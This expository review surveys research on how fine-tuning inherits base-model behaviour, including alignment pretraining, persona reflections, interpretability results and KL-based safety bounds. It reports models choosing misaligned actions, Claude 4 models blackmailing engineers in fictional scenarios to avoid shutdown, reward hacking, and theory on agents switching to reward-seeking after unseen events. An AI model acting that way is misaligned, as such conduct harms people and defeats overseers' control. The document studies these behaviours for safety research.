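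After post-training, the researchers also trained the models on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates stayed near their post-trained levels. Under the elasticity hypothesis, they should have moved back towards the base models' rates.

### Why misaligned documents led to a better-behaved model

The model pretrained on documents about misaligned AIs had the highest rate of misaligned choices before fine-tuning, 51%, but its rate fell to 21% afterwards, below the 34% of the model pretrained on ordinary data. Simple inheritance predicts the opposite order. The reversal also appeared on the textbook questions, so it doesn't depend on the situations in the synthetic documents.

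The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as earlier work found with toxic text. Speaker conditioning is one way to make this precise. Suppose the model has learned two equally likely AI characters, a villain that chooses the misaligned action 90% of the time and a well-behaved one that chooses it 12% of the time. On average, the model chooses that action 51% of the time. If post-training makes the well-behaved character eight times as likely as the villain, the rate falls to 21%. A model that has learned only one vague character, with a rate of 45%, would stay at 45% because post-training would have no other character to select.

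This means that two bases with similar average behaviour could respond very differently to the same examples. But these numbers were easy to fit, and the account fits another result less well. When the researchers added misaligned documents only in midtraining, the rate fell from 67% to 42%, and when they added them only at the very end, it fell from about 74% to 43%. With the same two characters and the same 8 to 1 update, the account would give 30% and 37%.

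These late additions left the models worse behaved than the one with ordinary data, as simple inheritance predicts, even though they used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the version with misaligned documents throughout. That version's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up. Each condition was run only once, so the reversal could be a real effect of early exposure or a peculiarity of that run.

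### What the two-choice questions can show

Each question appears with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary data was the most sensitive to order, so its 45% may reflect weak preferences as much as a learned expectation that AIs misbehave. The same applies to the difference between 45% and 51%, but not to the 9% scored by the model trained with aligned documents, because 9% is far from chance.

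The questions distinguish obviously good conduct from obviously bad conduct. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. But choosing an answer is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't complete long tasks.

The synthetic documents were also closely matched to the test questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 covered questions. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the large effect there shows that the model had learned more than particular answers, though the same AI system wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Fiction with kindly AI companions, which was less like the questions, had far less effect than the targeted documents when added to midtraining.

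### A persona from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, written in the voice of the future assistant, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. A special token marked the change of speaker, and the same token later introduced the assistant's answers in post-training. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

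One experiment compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on them only in midtraining. Both groups trained on the same text, so the main difference was when the reflections appeared. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections.

Early reflections had a larger effect on values, and the advantage grew with scale:

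| Advantage of early over late reflections | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |

Late reflections were at least as good at protecting models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* also found that adding aligned documents only at the very end gave the same 9% after post-training as adding them throughout. The two studies used different material and tests, so there is no general rule yet about the best time to intervene.

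One broad version of the Bayesian view treats pretraining itself as ideal Bayesian inference from a collection of documents. If that were right, the order of the documents would not matter, so the importance of timing is hard to reconcile with this version. The formula for fine-tuning avoids this problem because it takes the base model as given, regardless of how it was trained.

Citations of the constitution's numbered articles are more direct evidence of inheritance. For each of five articles in turn, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited it. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. Fine-tuning had taught the assistant to cite articles, but its knowledge of the missing ones could only have come from pretraining.

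The reflections reduced risky choices when the fine-tuning answers matched their voice, but most of that benefit disappeared with the original answers to the same prompts. Speaker conditioning can explain this. Answers in the matching voice are strong evidence that the assistant is the speaker from the reflections, while answers in another style suggest a different speaker. However, one generator wrote both the reflections and the matching answers, so shared style may have contributed as much as shared values.

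To see how long the effects lasted, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them got worse at following the constitution and made risky choices more often, but the models with early reflections still did better than the others. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Refusals and values may therefore depend on different things, but the researchers measured values from the probabilities of fixed answers, which may be more stable than what a model writes freely. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% and also restored the values.

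### Tests on larger models

The larger experiments add their documents during midtraining, which takes much less compute than pretraining a new model from scratch. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining on larger open models.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the closest thing to a replication. OpenAI trained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025, on 340 million tokens of Geodesic's aligned or misaligned documents. A third version skipped this step. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

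The gaps did not carry over to more realistic tests. In conversations, the versions trained with aligned and misaligned documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version with misaligned documents did better than the one with aligned documents. OpenAI found no significant difference between the three versions' average scores on its tests of agents, which include chances to cheat on impossible coding tasks. This is the best evidence that the original effect may be narrow. It also makes the reversal in the smaller models seem less likely to be a fluke, since training on misaligned documents again did not make a model reliably worse.

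Anthropic obtained a more encouraging result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, had not covered such situations, and that the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had mostly changed the Claude character.

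They then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by ordinary chat fine-tuning. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. That training targeted harmlessness, which may explain why the effect lasted there but faded under OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which had no safety component.

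Unrelated fine-tuning can also remove such an effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on question-and-answer pairs. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the initial comparison is weak evidence about which format works better.

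Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much fine-tuning evidence it takes to overcome a midtrained prior. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented job, assigning crews to trading ships. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been midtrained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been midtrained on the others.

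Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut the first figure from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. It is also roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. The ambiguous examples are equally likely under both policies, so only the 164 others provide evidence for one over the other. The log-odds shifted by about 4.1 nats, or only 0.025 nats per conflicting example. A strict follower of the charter would never make the choices in those examples, so an ideal learner would have shifted even faster.

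Other results are harder to explain as a change of speaker. After the conflicting examples, the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Midtraining also only partly taught the model to follow rules that fine-tuning had not demonstrated. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

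The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, training on text about the charter raised compliance by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model could reason in writing, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

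## What fine-tuning adds or rewrites inside the model

Tests of a model's output can't fully settle whether fine-tuning reweighted a behaviour or rewrote it, because the difference is inside the network. Researchers can look for it by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, or by copying activity from one model into another.

This is only indirect evidence for or against the Bayesian formula, because the formula specifies how probable each answer should be, not how the network computes that probability. A fine-tuned network could match the posterior exactly using entirely new mechanisms, or fail to match it even if the base model's mechanisms remain intact.

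### The directions behind repetition and sycophancy

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues studied two unwanted behaviours: repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it goes along with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they followed four steps:

1. Run the model on texts with and without the behaviour, and record the activity of its internal units. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 units of the kind they examined.
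2. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the behaviour from as few units as possible. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 26 units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy.
3. Find the main directions in which the activity of these units varies. A direction is a pattern of units that rise and fall together.
4. Repeat the analysis after training and compare the new directions with the old ones.

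Strengthening the repetition directions made all 23 tested models repeat themselves more, by an average of 12 percentage points between the lowest and highest settings.

They compared two sets of directions using an overlap score, the average squared cosine of the angles between the sets. The score is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. If every angle were 30 degrees, the score would be 0.75.

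Wang and colleagues then trained copies of the Llama base model to show more or less of each behaviour. They used SFT on examples for some copies and DPO for others, with pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. The average overlap with the base's directions was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's internal geometry, while reward-based training mostly reweights it. The Bayesian view would suggest this, since only DPO has a term for distance from the base.

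### Whether DPO moved less because it did less

The comparison isn't fair because the two methods didn't change the behaviour by similar amounts. In the table, the repetition rate is the share of three-character sequences in the output that repeat earlier ones. The sycophancy rate is the probability the model assigns to the sycophantic answer.

| Behaviour and method | Overlap, trained to increase it | Overlap, trained to reduce it | Rate, trained to increase it | Rate, trained to reduce it |
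|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 37% |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 40% | 43% |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.77 | 0.80 | 89% | 44% |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 37% | 34% |

The two SFT models differed by 35 percentage points on repetition and 44 on sycophancy. The two DPO models differed by only about 3 points on each behaviour, and on repetition the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

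DPO probably did so little because the training was much lighter. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was a twentieth of SFT's, and it ran for 60 steps, compared with 100 to 600 for SFT. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved, was 33 to 200 times as large for SFT.

Even the small movement under DPO may be mostly measurement noise. After 6 of the 60 steps, both sycophancy runs had an overlap of 0.950 and a sycophancy rate of 35.5%, although they were training on opposite preferences. About four fifths of the overlap's final shortfall from 1 had therefore appeared before the runs visibly diverged.

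The repetition scores may include noise from the classifier that selects units. Overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 equal 24/25 and 23/25, and the reported angles are what we would expect if one or two of 25 directions had turned by about 90 degrees while the others stayed still. The classifier would easily produce this pattern by selecting one or two different units after training, while gradual movement would be unlikely to produce it.

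In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues applied the same light DPO to the model that SFT had already made repetitive. Its repetition rate rose from 72% to 94%, and its overlap with the base fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The penalty here was for moving away from the SFT model rather than the base, so the result doesn't contradict the formula. But it suggests that DPO moves the directions when it changes behaviour substantially.

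The experiment therefore doesn't show that DPO reweights whereas SFT rewrites. Wang and colleagues report that DPO usually made only modest changes to how strongly activity entered the original region and how much the output responded to it. Reweighting would involve these same changes, so the DPO runs are mostly evidence that little changed at all. A better test would train models with each method until their behaviour had shifted equally, then compare the overlaps.

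The SFT results are more informative because the behaviour did change. In the SFT models, the directions moved, but the base's original directions still separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it 81% to 97% as well as the new ones did. "Rewriting" therefore seems too strong a word for the change.

Ordinary post-training gives similar results in public models. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the sycophancy directions in ten base models corresponded to those in their instruction-tuned versions on the same examples. The average correlation was 0.75 for these pairs, 0.48 for models from different families, and about 0.22 for randomly chosen units. Strengthening the directions for repetition had a larger effect on the instruction-tuned version in seven of the ten pairs, so instruction tuning had clearly not removed the mechanism.

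### Giving one model's reading of a prompt to another

A second approach is to find the stage of answering at which a fine-tuned behaviour arises. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every attention layer. When it generates the answer, the earlier text can influence the next token only through these stored vectors, called the KV cache. Fine-tuning could therefore change behaviour by changing how the model processes the prompt, how it generates the answer, or both.

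In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated these possibilities. They fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks by training a small set of added weights. They then had a fine-tuned model process a prompt and passed its KV cache, the stored results of that processing, to the original model, which generated the answer. They also tested the reverse, with the original model processing the prompt and the fine-tuned model generating the answer.

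| What the fine-tuning taught | Original model with the fine-tuned reading | Fine-tuned model with the original reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment | Often shows it, though less reliably | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities, such as extracting data into an unfamiliar format | Mostly can't do the task | Mostly still can |

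Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of general questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model never gave such answers on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's stored representations of the prompt and the answer so far.

This fits the idea of fine-tuning as conditioning quite well. An ordinary prompt also affects a model's answer through the KV cache, so the original model was in effect responding to a context it hadn't read. If its unchanged weights can produce misaligned answers from that context, it already had much of the machinery for producing them. Loos and Eberle likewise suggest that fine-tuning activates behaviour the original model can already express. They add that an explicit instruction in the prompt could produce all the conventions.

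The relevant changes are concentrated at a few tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, much of the shift towards the fine-tuned model's predictions came from the system prompt and the tokens that mark conversation turns. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach a behaviour to them. The last token before the answer was especially important for dispositions.

Something similar seems to happen in ordinary post-training. Loos and Eberle report that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recovered much of a chat model's output distribution by combining its internal activity at the formatting tokens with its base model's activity at all other tokens. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem without the chat formatting, continued the text as a base model would.

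Capabilities are different. For the data-extraction task, the names, unit conversions and codes appeared only in the training examples, so fine-tuning had to add this information, and most of it ended up in the weights the model uses while writing. But a failed transfer doesn't always mean that the original model lacks an ability. Loos and Eberle cite work in which a specially trained KV cache gave an unchanged model reasoning skills comparable to those from fine-tuning. Their own result shows where standard fine-tuning tends to put a skill.

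### How harder training changes the picture

The original models in this experiment were already instruction-tuned. The results therefore show that later fine-tuning can reuse an assistant's existing behaviour, but not that this behaviour came from pretraining. Repeating the experiment with base models would test whether it did.

The pattern also weakens at higher learning rates. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer in German at the standard rate, it stopped doing so if it had to use the original model's reading. When trained at 10 times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time under the same condition, and at 20 times, 86%. At all three rates, the original model answered in German when it used the fine-tuned model's reading. The higher rates had therefore added the behaviour to the weights used for writing without removing it from the reading.

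Fine-tuning all of the model's weights had a larger effect. At the highest learning rate that Loos and Eberle tested, the fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time even when it used the original model's reading. The original model answered in German only 21% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's reading. Most of the behaviour at that learning rate was therefore in how the fine-tuned model wrote. The same German examples can produce a change that looks like conditioning or one that looks more like rewriting, depending on how hard developers train the model.

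This makes the difference in learning rates between SFT and DPO in Wang and colleagues' experiment even more important, because a light run of SFT might also have left the directions almost unchanged.

### Features that carry over and features that don't

Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version. For this to happen, many of the base model's features must still exist after post-training and have similar meanings. This test is better at finding old features than new ones, though, because an autoencoder trained on the base model has no features for concepts that appeared during post-training.

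*Persona Vectors* (2025) suggests that prompting and fine-tuning work through some of the same internal mechanisms. It identified directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and found that system prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning could all shift the model along these directions. We would expect this if fine-tuning worked like additional context.

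But some features appear to be specific to post-trained models. Loos and Eberle report that Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such features in a chat model, many of them active on the formatting tokens. A feature that marks the end of the user's turn, for example, would be of little use to a network that had rarely seen the chat format. These new features could help the model recognise when to play the Assistant, which would be compatible with a loose version of speaker conditioning. Even so, fine-tuning would have added something to the network rather than only reweighting hypotheses it already had.

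The evidence on new skills is as mixed as in the pass@k studies. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes uncommon in pretraining data, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Post-training may also add habits that no plausible speaker would have. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They suggest that the network is portraying an Assistant with contradictory traits, but a learned reflex is a simpler explanation. Testing the base model on the same questions would show whether post-training created the bias.

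### A preference outside the Assistant's turn

The coin-flip experiment described earlier is harder to explain as a reuse of mechanisms from pretraining. In the example where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" 88 times the probability of "tails", the model was to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails.

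Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers with each of five that it avoids, and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped. Across these 50 messages, the model gave substantially more probability to whichever outcome led to the preferred task. Because of the swap, a general bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the overall result.

Speaker conditioning would need an extra hypothesis to explain this, such as that conversations tend to go the way the Assistant would like. But the base model's predictions usually stayed close to even odds, so they showed little sign of such a tendency.

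Output reweighting could also explain this. Under the token-level rule, a token becomes more probable if it leads to answers that earn more reward. After "heads", the Assistant can give a correct and helpful answer. After "tails", it has to refuse, and refusals may earn less on average. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of about 0.45 would turn even odds into 88 to 1 in favour of "heads". The rule doesn't formally apply here, because the model doesn't write the user's messages during training. But the same weights predict both sides of the conversation, so a tendency to favour high-reward tokens in the Assistant's messages could spread to predictions of the user's.

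If this explanation is right, the coin-flip result is evidence against speaker conditioning but not against the Bayesian formula. It is also less reassuring than an explanation based on the Assistant's character, because the preference would affect the network's predictions in general. Nobody has tested it, and the explanations that Marks and colleagues propose remain possible.

### Which Bayesian claims survive

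In the strictest version of speaker conditioning, fine-tuning only changes how much weight the model gives to speakers the base model could already represent. This is very hard to maintain as a complete account because it doesn't explain a data format that a model learned entirely from its training examples, features specific to post-trained models, or a preference about coin flips in someone else's message.

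The evidence fits much better with the weaker claim that training a disposition or a style mostly changes when the network uses features and directions it already has. The support is strongest for light fine-tuning of small models. It is weaker for long post-training of frontier models, because harder training moved the German behaviour into other parts of the computation and because few outsiders can inspect those models.

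This work leaves output reweighting largely untested, because measuring directions or copying a KV cache doesn't show whether the odds between equally rewarded answers stayed the same. It would be useful to repeat the coin-flip experiment on an open model after each stage of post-training. If the model already preferred pleasant tasks after SFT, before it had received any reward, the reward-based explanation would be wrong.

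## Is the pretrained distribution a safe base?

If fine-tuned models inherit much of their behaviour, it matters whether the behaviour they inherit is safe. The safety argument for staying close to the base has three premises:

1. The base model rarely does anything catastrophic.
2. Fine-tuning keeps the model close to the base.
3. Events that are rare under the base stay rare in any model close to it.

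If all three hold, catastrophes stay rare after fine-tuning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call this an appealing and popular way to avoid disaster, but argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it becomes unreliable for capable agents.

### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a base model safe could mean any of four things:

- Low average harm: over all of its ordinary use, the model does little harm.
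- Low harm in the tail: its rare worst outputs are not disastrous, or are rare enough to accept.
- Safety in unusual contexts: harm stays rare even in situations that seldom come up.
- Safety under optimisation: harm stays rare when training, or a search through many outputs, favours whatever scores highest.

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million on average. The risk might be the same in every conversation, or it might be 1% in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 conversations and zero elsewhere. The expected number of catastrophes in ordinary use is the same either way. But in the second case, anyone who can bring about the dangerous situation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time. Training that happens to reward the catastrophic action in that situation could also reinforce it much more easily, because the model already takes that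 action 1% of the time there, rather than one time in a million.

### Whether catastrophes are rare under the base

A base model imitates whoever might have written the text it is given, including cruel people, criminals and fictional AIs. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful instructions, and the ordinary base model in *Alignment Pretraining* often chose the misaligned action when asked to act as an AI. Judged by average harm on such prompts, base models are not safe.

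Premise 1 is about catastrophes, though, not nasty paragraphs. Serious harm usually requires getting many steps right, and base models are poor at long tasks. If a harmful plan has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the plan about once in 70,000 attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to useful plans, which weakens this defence. Developers fine-tune models to make them reliable over many steps. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, and the skill carries over to harmful plans, the model completes 60% of the harmful plans it starts. That is about 42,000 times the original rate, with no change in how often it starts one. Premise 1 is therefore most convincing where the base is capable of the harm but seldom attempts it, because a good record that is due to incompetence is weak evidence about the model that developers will release.

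### Whether training stays close

Earlier sections give mixed evidence on premise 2. Some training methods have no KL penalty, and others usually measure distance from a model that has already had some post-training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one whose developers argued that a large divergence is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

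Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base can also make it less useful. If the base completes a valuable task once in a billion tries, a fine-tuned model that always completes it must have a KL divergence from the base of at least ln 1,000,000,000, or about 20.7 nats, on that task. A KL limit loose enough to allow this would also allow a model that always does something harmful that the base does once in a billion tries.

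### How much a rare event can grow

Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, so we can check it. Let q be the probability of a catastrophic answer under the base and p its probability after fine-tuning. Sorting all answers into "catastrophic" and "other" can't increase the KL divergence, so a model within a given KL budget must satisfy

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ] ≤ budget

If q is one in a million, a KL limit of 10 nats allows p to be as high as 76%. Even a limit of 1 nat allows 9.5%, and 0.1 nats allows 1.2%. KL uses the logarithm of each probability ratio, so multiplying a probability by 760,000 adds only about 13.5 nats each time the event happens.

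A limit on the ratio itself behaves very differently. If no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base, the one-in-a-million event can't exceed one in 10,000. Between these two lies the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as its order-1 case and penalises large ratios more heavily as the order increases. The table gives the highest probability that each kind of limit allows:

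| Probability under the base | KL of 10 nats | Order-2 Rényi divergence of 10 nats | Ratio of at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 76% | 15% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 1 in 10 billion |

Under the KL limit, making the event a million times rarer in the base only halves the highest probability it can reach. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, in general, under a fixed KL limit, the highest probability an action can reach shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/q), where q is the action's probability in the base. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence, it shrinks much faster, in proportion to the square root of q.

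The first column is a worst case, however. A model reaches 76% only if training uses the whole budget to make the catastrophe more likely. Under the posterior formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, an answer can become at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was in the base. The one-in-a-million event therefore reaches at most 2.2%, and only if it gets a reward of 1 while everything else gets 0. If ordinary answers get 0.8 instead, the event rises to about 7 in a million. If they get more than the catastrophe does, it becomes rarer than it was in the base.

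*SAGE* (2026) proves a more general version for cases where only rare outcomes earn any reward. The probability of any event then changes by at most (e^(R/β) − 1) times the base's chance of a rewarded outcome, where R is the highest reward. *SAGE* presents this as a drawback, because the bound that limits rare disasters also stops training from making much use of rare successes.

Some common methods limit the ratio without a KL term. If developers generate 100 answers and keep the one that scores highest, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as before. Training only on successful answers, which Russo calls success conditioning, has a similar limit. If 20% of the base's answers succeed, an ideal version of this method makes no answer more than five times as likely. Russo proves that the ideal version never lowers the success rate, and that it hardly changes the model when it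 fails. These guarantees apply to a single round with a correct definition of success. Three rounds, each with a 20% success rate, could make an answer 125 times as likely.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement about KL, but close to true for a single round of training that reaches the posterior with a reward with a modest upper limit. Even then, harm is limited only relative to the base. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. A small KL guarantees little hacking only if the reference model seldom hacks.

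### Why an imitator can be a poor anchor in new situations

Cohen and colleagues consider a base model trained to predict what trusted people would do. Suppose these people never take a certain action, but the base gives it a probability of 0.5%, and the fine-tuned model matches the base exactly. The KL between the fine-tuned model and the base is then zero, and the KL from the trusted people to the base is only 0.005 nats. But the KL from the fine-tuned model to the trusted people is infinite, because the model gives positive probability to an action they never take.

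Pretraining makes this gap likely because it minimises the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This penalises a model much more for ruling out things people write than for giving some probability to things they would never write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also observe this, and suggest that the loss of variety in reinforcement learning could even help safety by removing some of these inhuman outputs.

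The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised base model. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, gives more initial weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express, and updates by Bayes' rule. The proof shows how little it costs to turn this imitator into something else:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people act, and choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first time the next action would probably send an email to the White House.
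2. Write a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens, and afterwards chooses actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, D, so its initial weight is at least 2^−D times that of the first.
4. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
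5. When it does happen, at least a 2^−D share of the imitator's probability supports the reward-seeking behaviour. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour for at most 0.69 × D nats.

D covers the programs for the reward function, for recognising the event and for one number the search needs, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good plan. The bound does not depend on how well the trusted people behave or on how long the agent keeps acting after the switch. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The paper proves that the minimum complexity of the remaining events grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

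The result assumes that the reward differs from what the designers want, so that earning nearly maximal reward is bad. It also assumes that the agent can find the reward-seeking policy, since the theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the budget. Finally, it assumes that the base is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which nobody can compute.

The size of D also matters. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to about 14 bits, and no program that searches through plans is that short. If D were 1,000 bits, the switch could add up to about 690 nats of KL. A tight limit on the agent's whole lifetime would rule that out, but developers usually think about KL per token or per answer. A limit averaging 0.001 nats per token would allow 690 nats over 690,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total.

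### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. Because they had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, they designed the agent so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

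With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of it to keep the replies empty but could not do so completely.

Most of the KL divergence accumulated in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent added almost no KL divergence by staying silent. Lengthening the conversations without raising the KL budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. The average KL per token fell, but the behaviour was no closer to the base model's.

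GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7%. Ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model. They did not measure how real teachers behave, so this conclusion rests on their judgement.

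The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can find a simple, inhuman pattern in a base model and entrench it while diverging little from that model. It does not show that agents will wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue reward. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence did not come from its high reward, so the part of their theory that links simplicity to high reward remains untested. The reward was easy to exploit because it gave half marks for an empty reply, and the resulting failure was harmless.

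The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, an equally weighted average is 1%, but the cautious imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the trusted people.

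This would make premise 3 hold for anything the trusted people never do, but there is no practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also sometimes stop and wait for help, and staying close to human behaviour would limit how far it could surpass people.

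### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a perfectly trustworthy base may offer little protection if the reward is badly wrong for a few answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

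With heavy tails, a model can get an enormous average reward at almost no distance from the base. Suppose the base's chance of an answer with a reward above t is 1/t³. Compare this with an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t). In each row of the table, a model produces such answers often enough to add at least 10 to its average reward:

| Reward above | How often the model produces it | KL needed, heavy tail | KL needed, exponential tail |
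|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the more extreme the answer, the less the model has to depart from the base to gain the same amount of reward. It can behave exactly like the base 99.999% of the time and still get its reward from rare answers that exploit an error. Its average harm might look acceptable even though its worst outputs are whichever answers score highest under the faulty reward. The Bayesian formula also fails here, because the average of exp(r/β) over the base's answers is infinite, so no posterior exists. Real models have finitely many possible answers and therefore always have a posterior, but it may concentrate on the most extreme errors.

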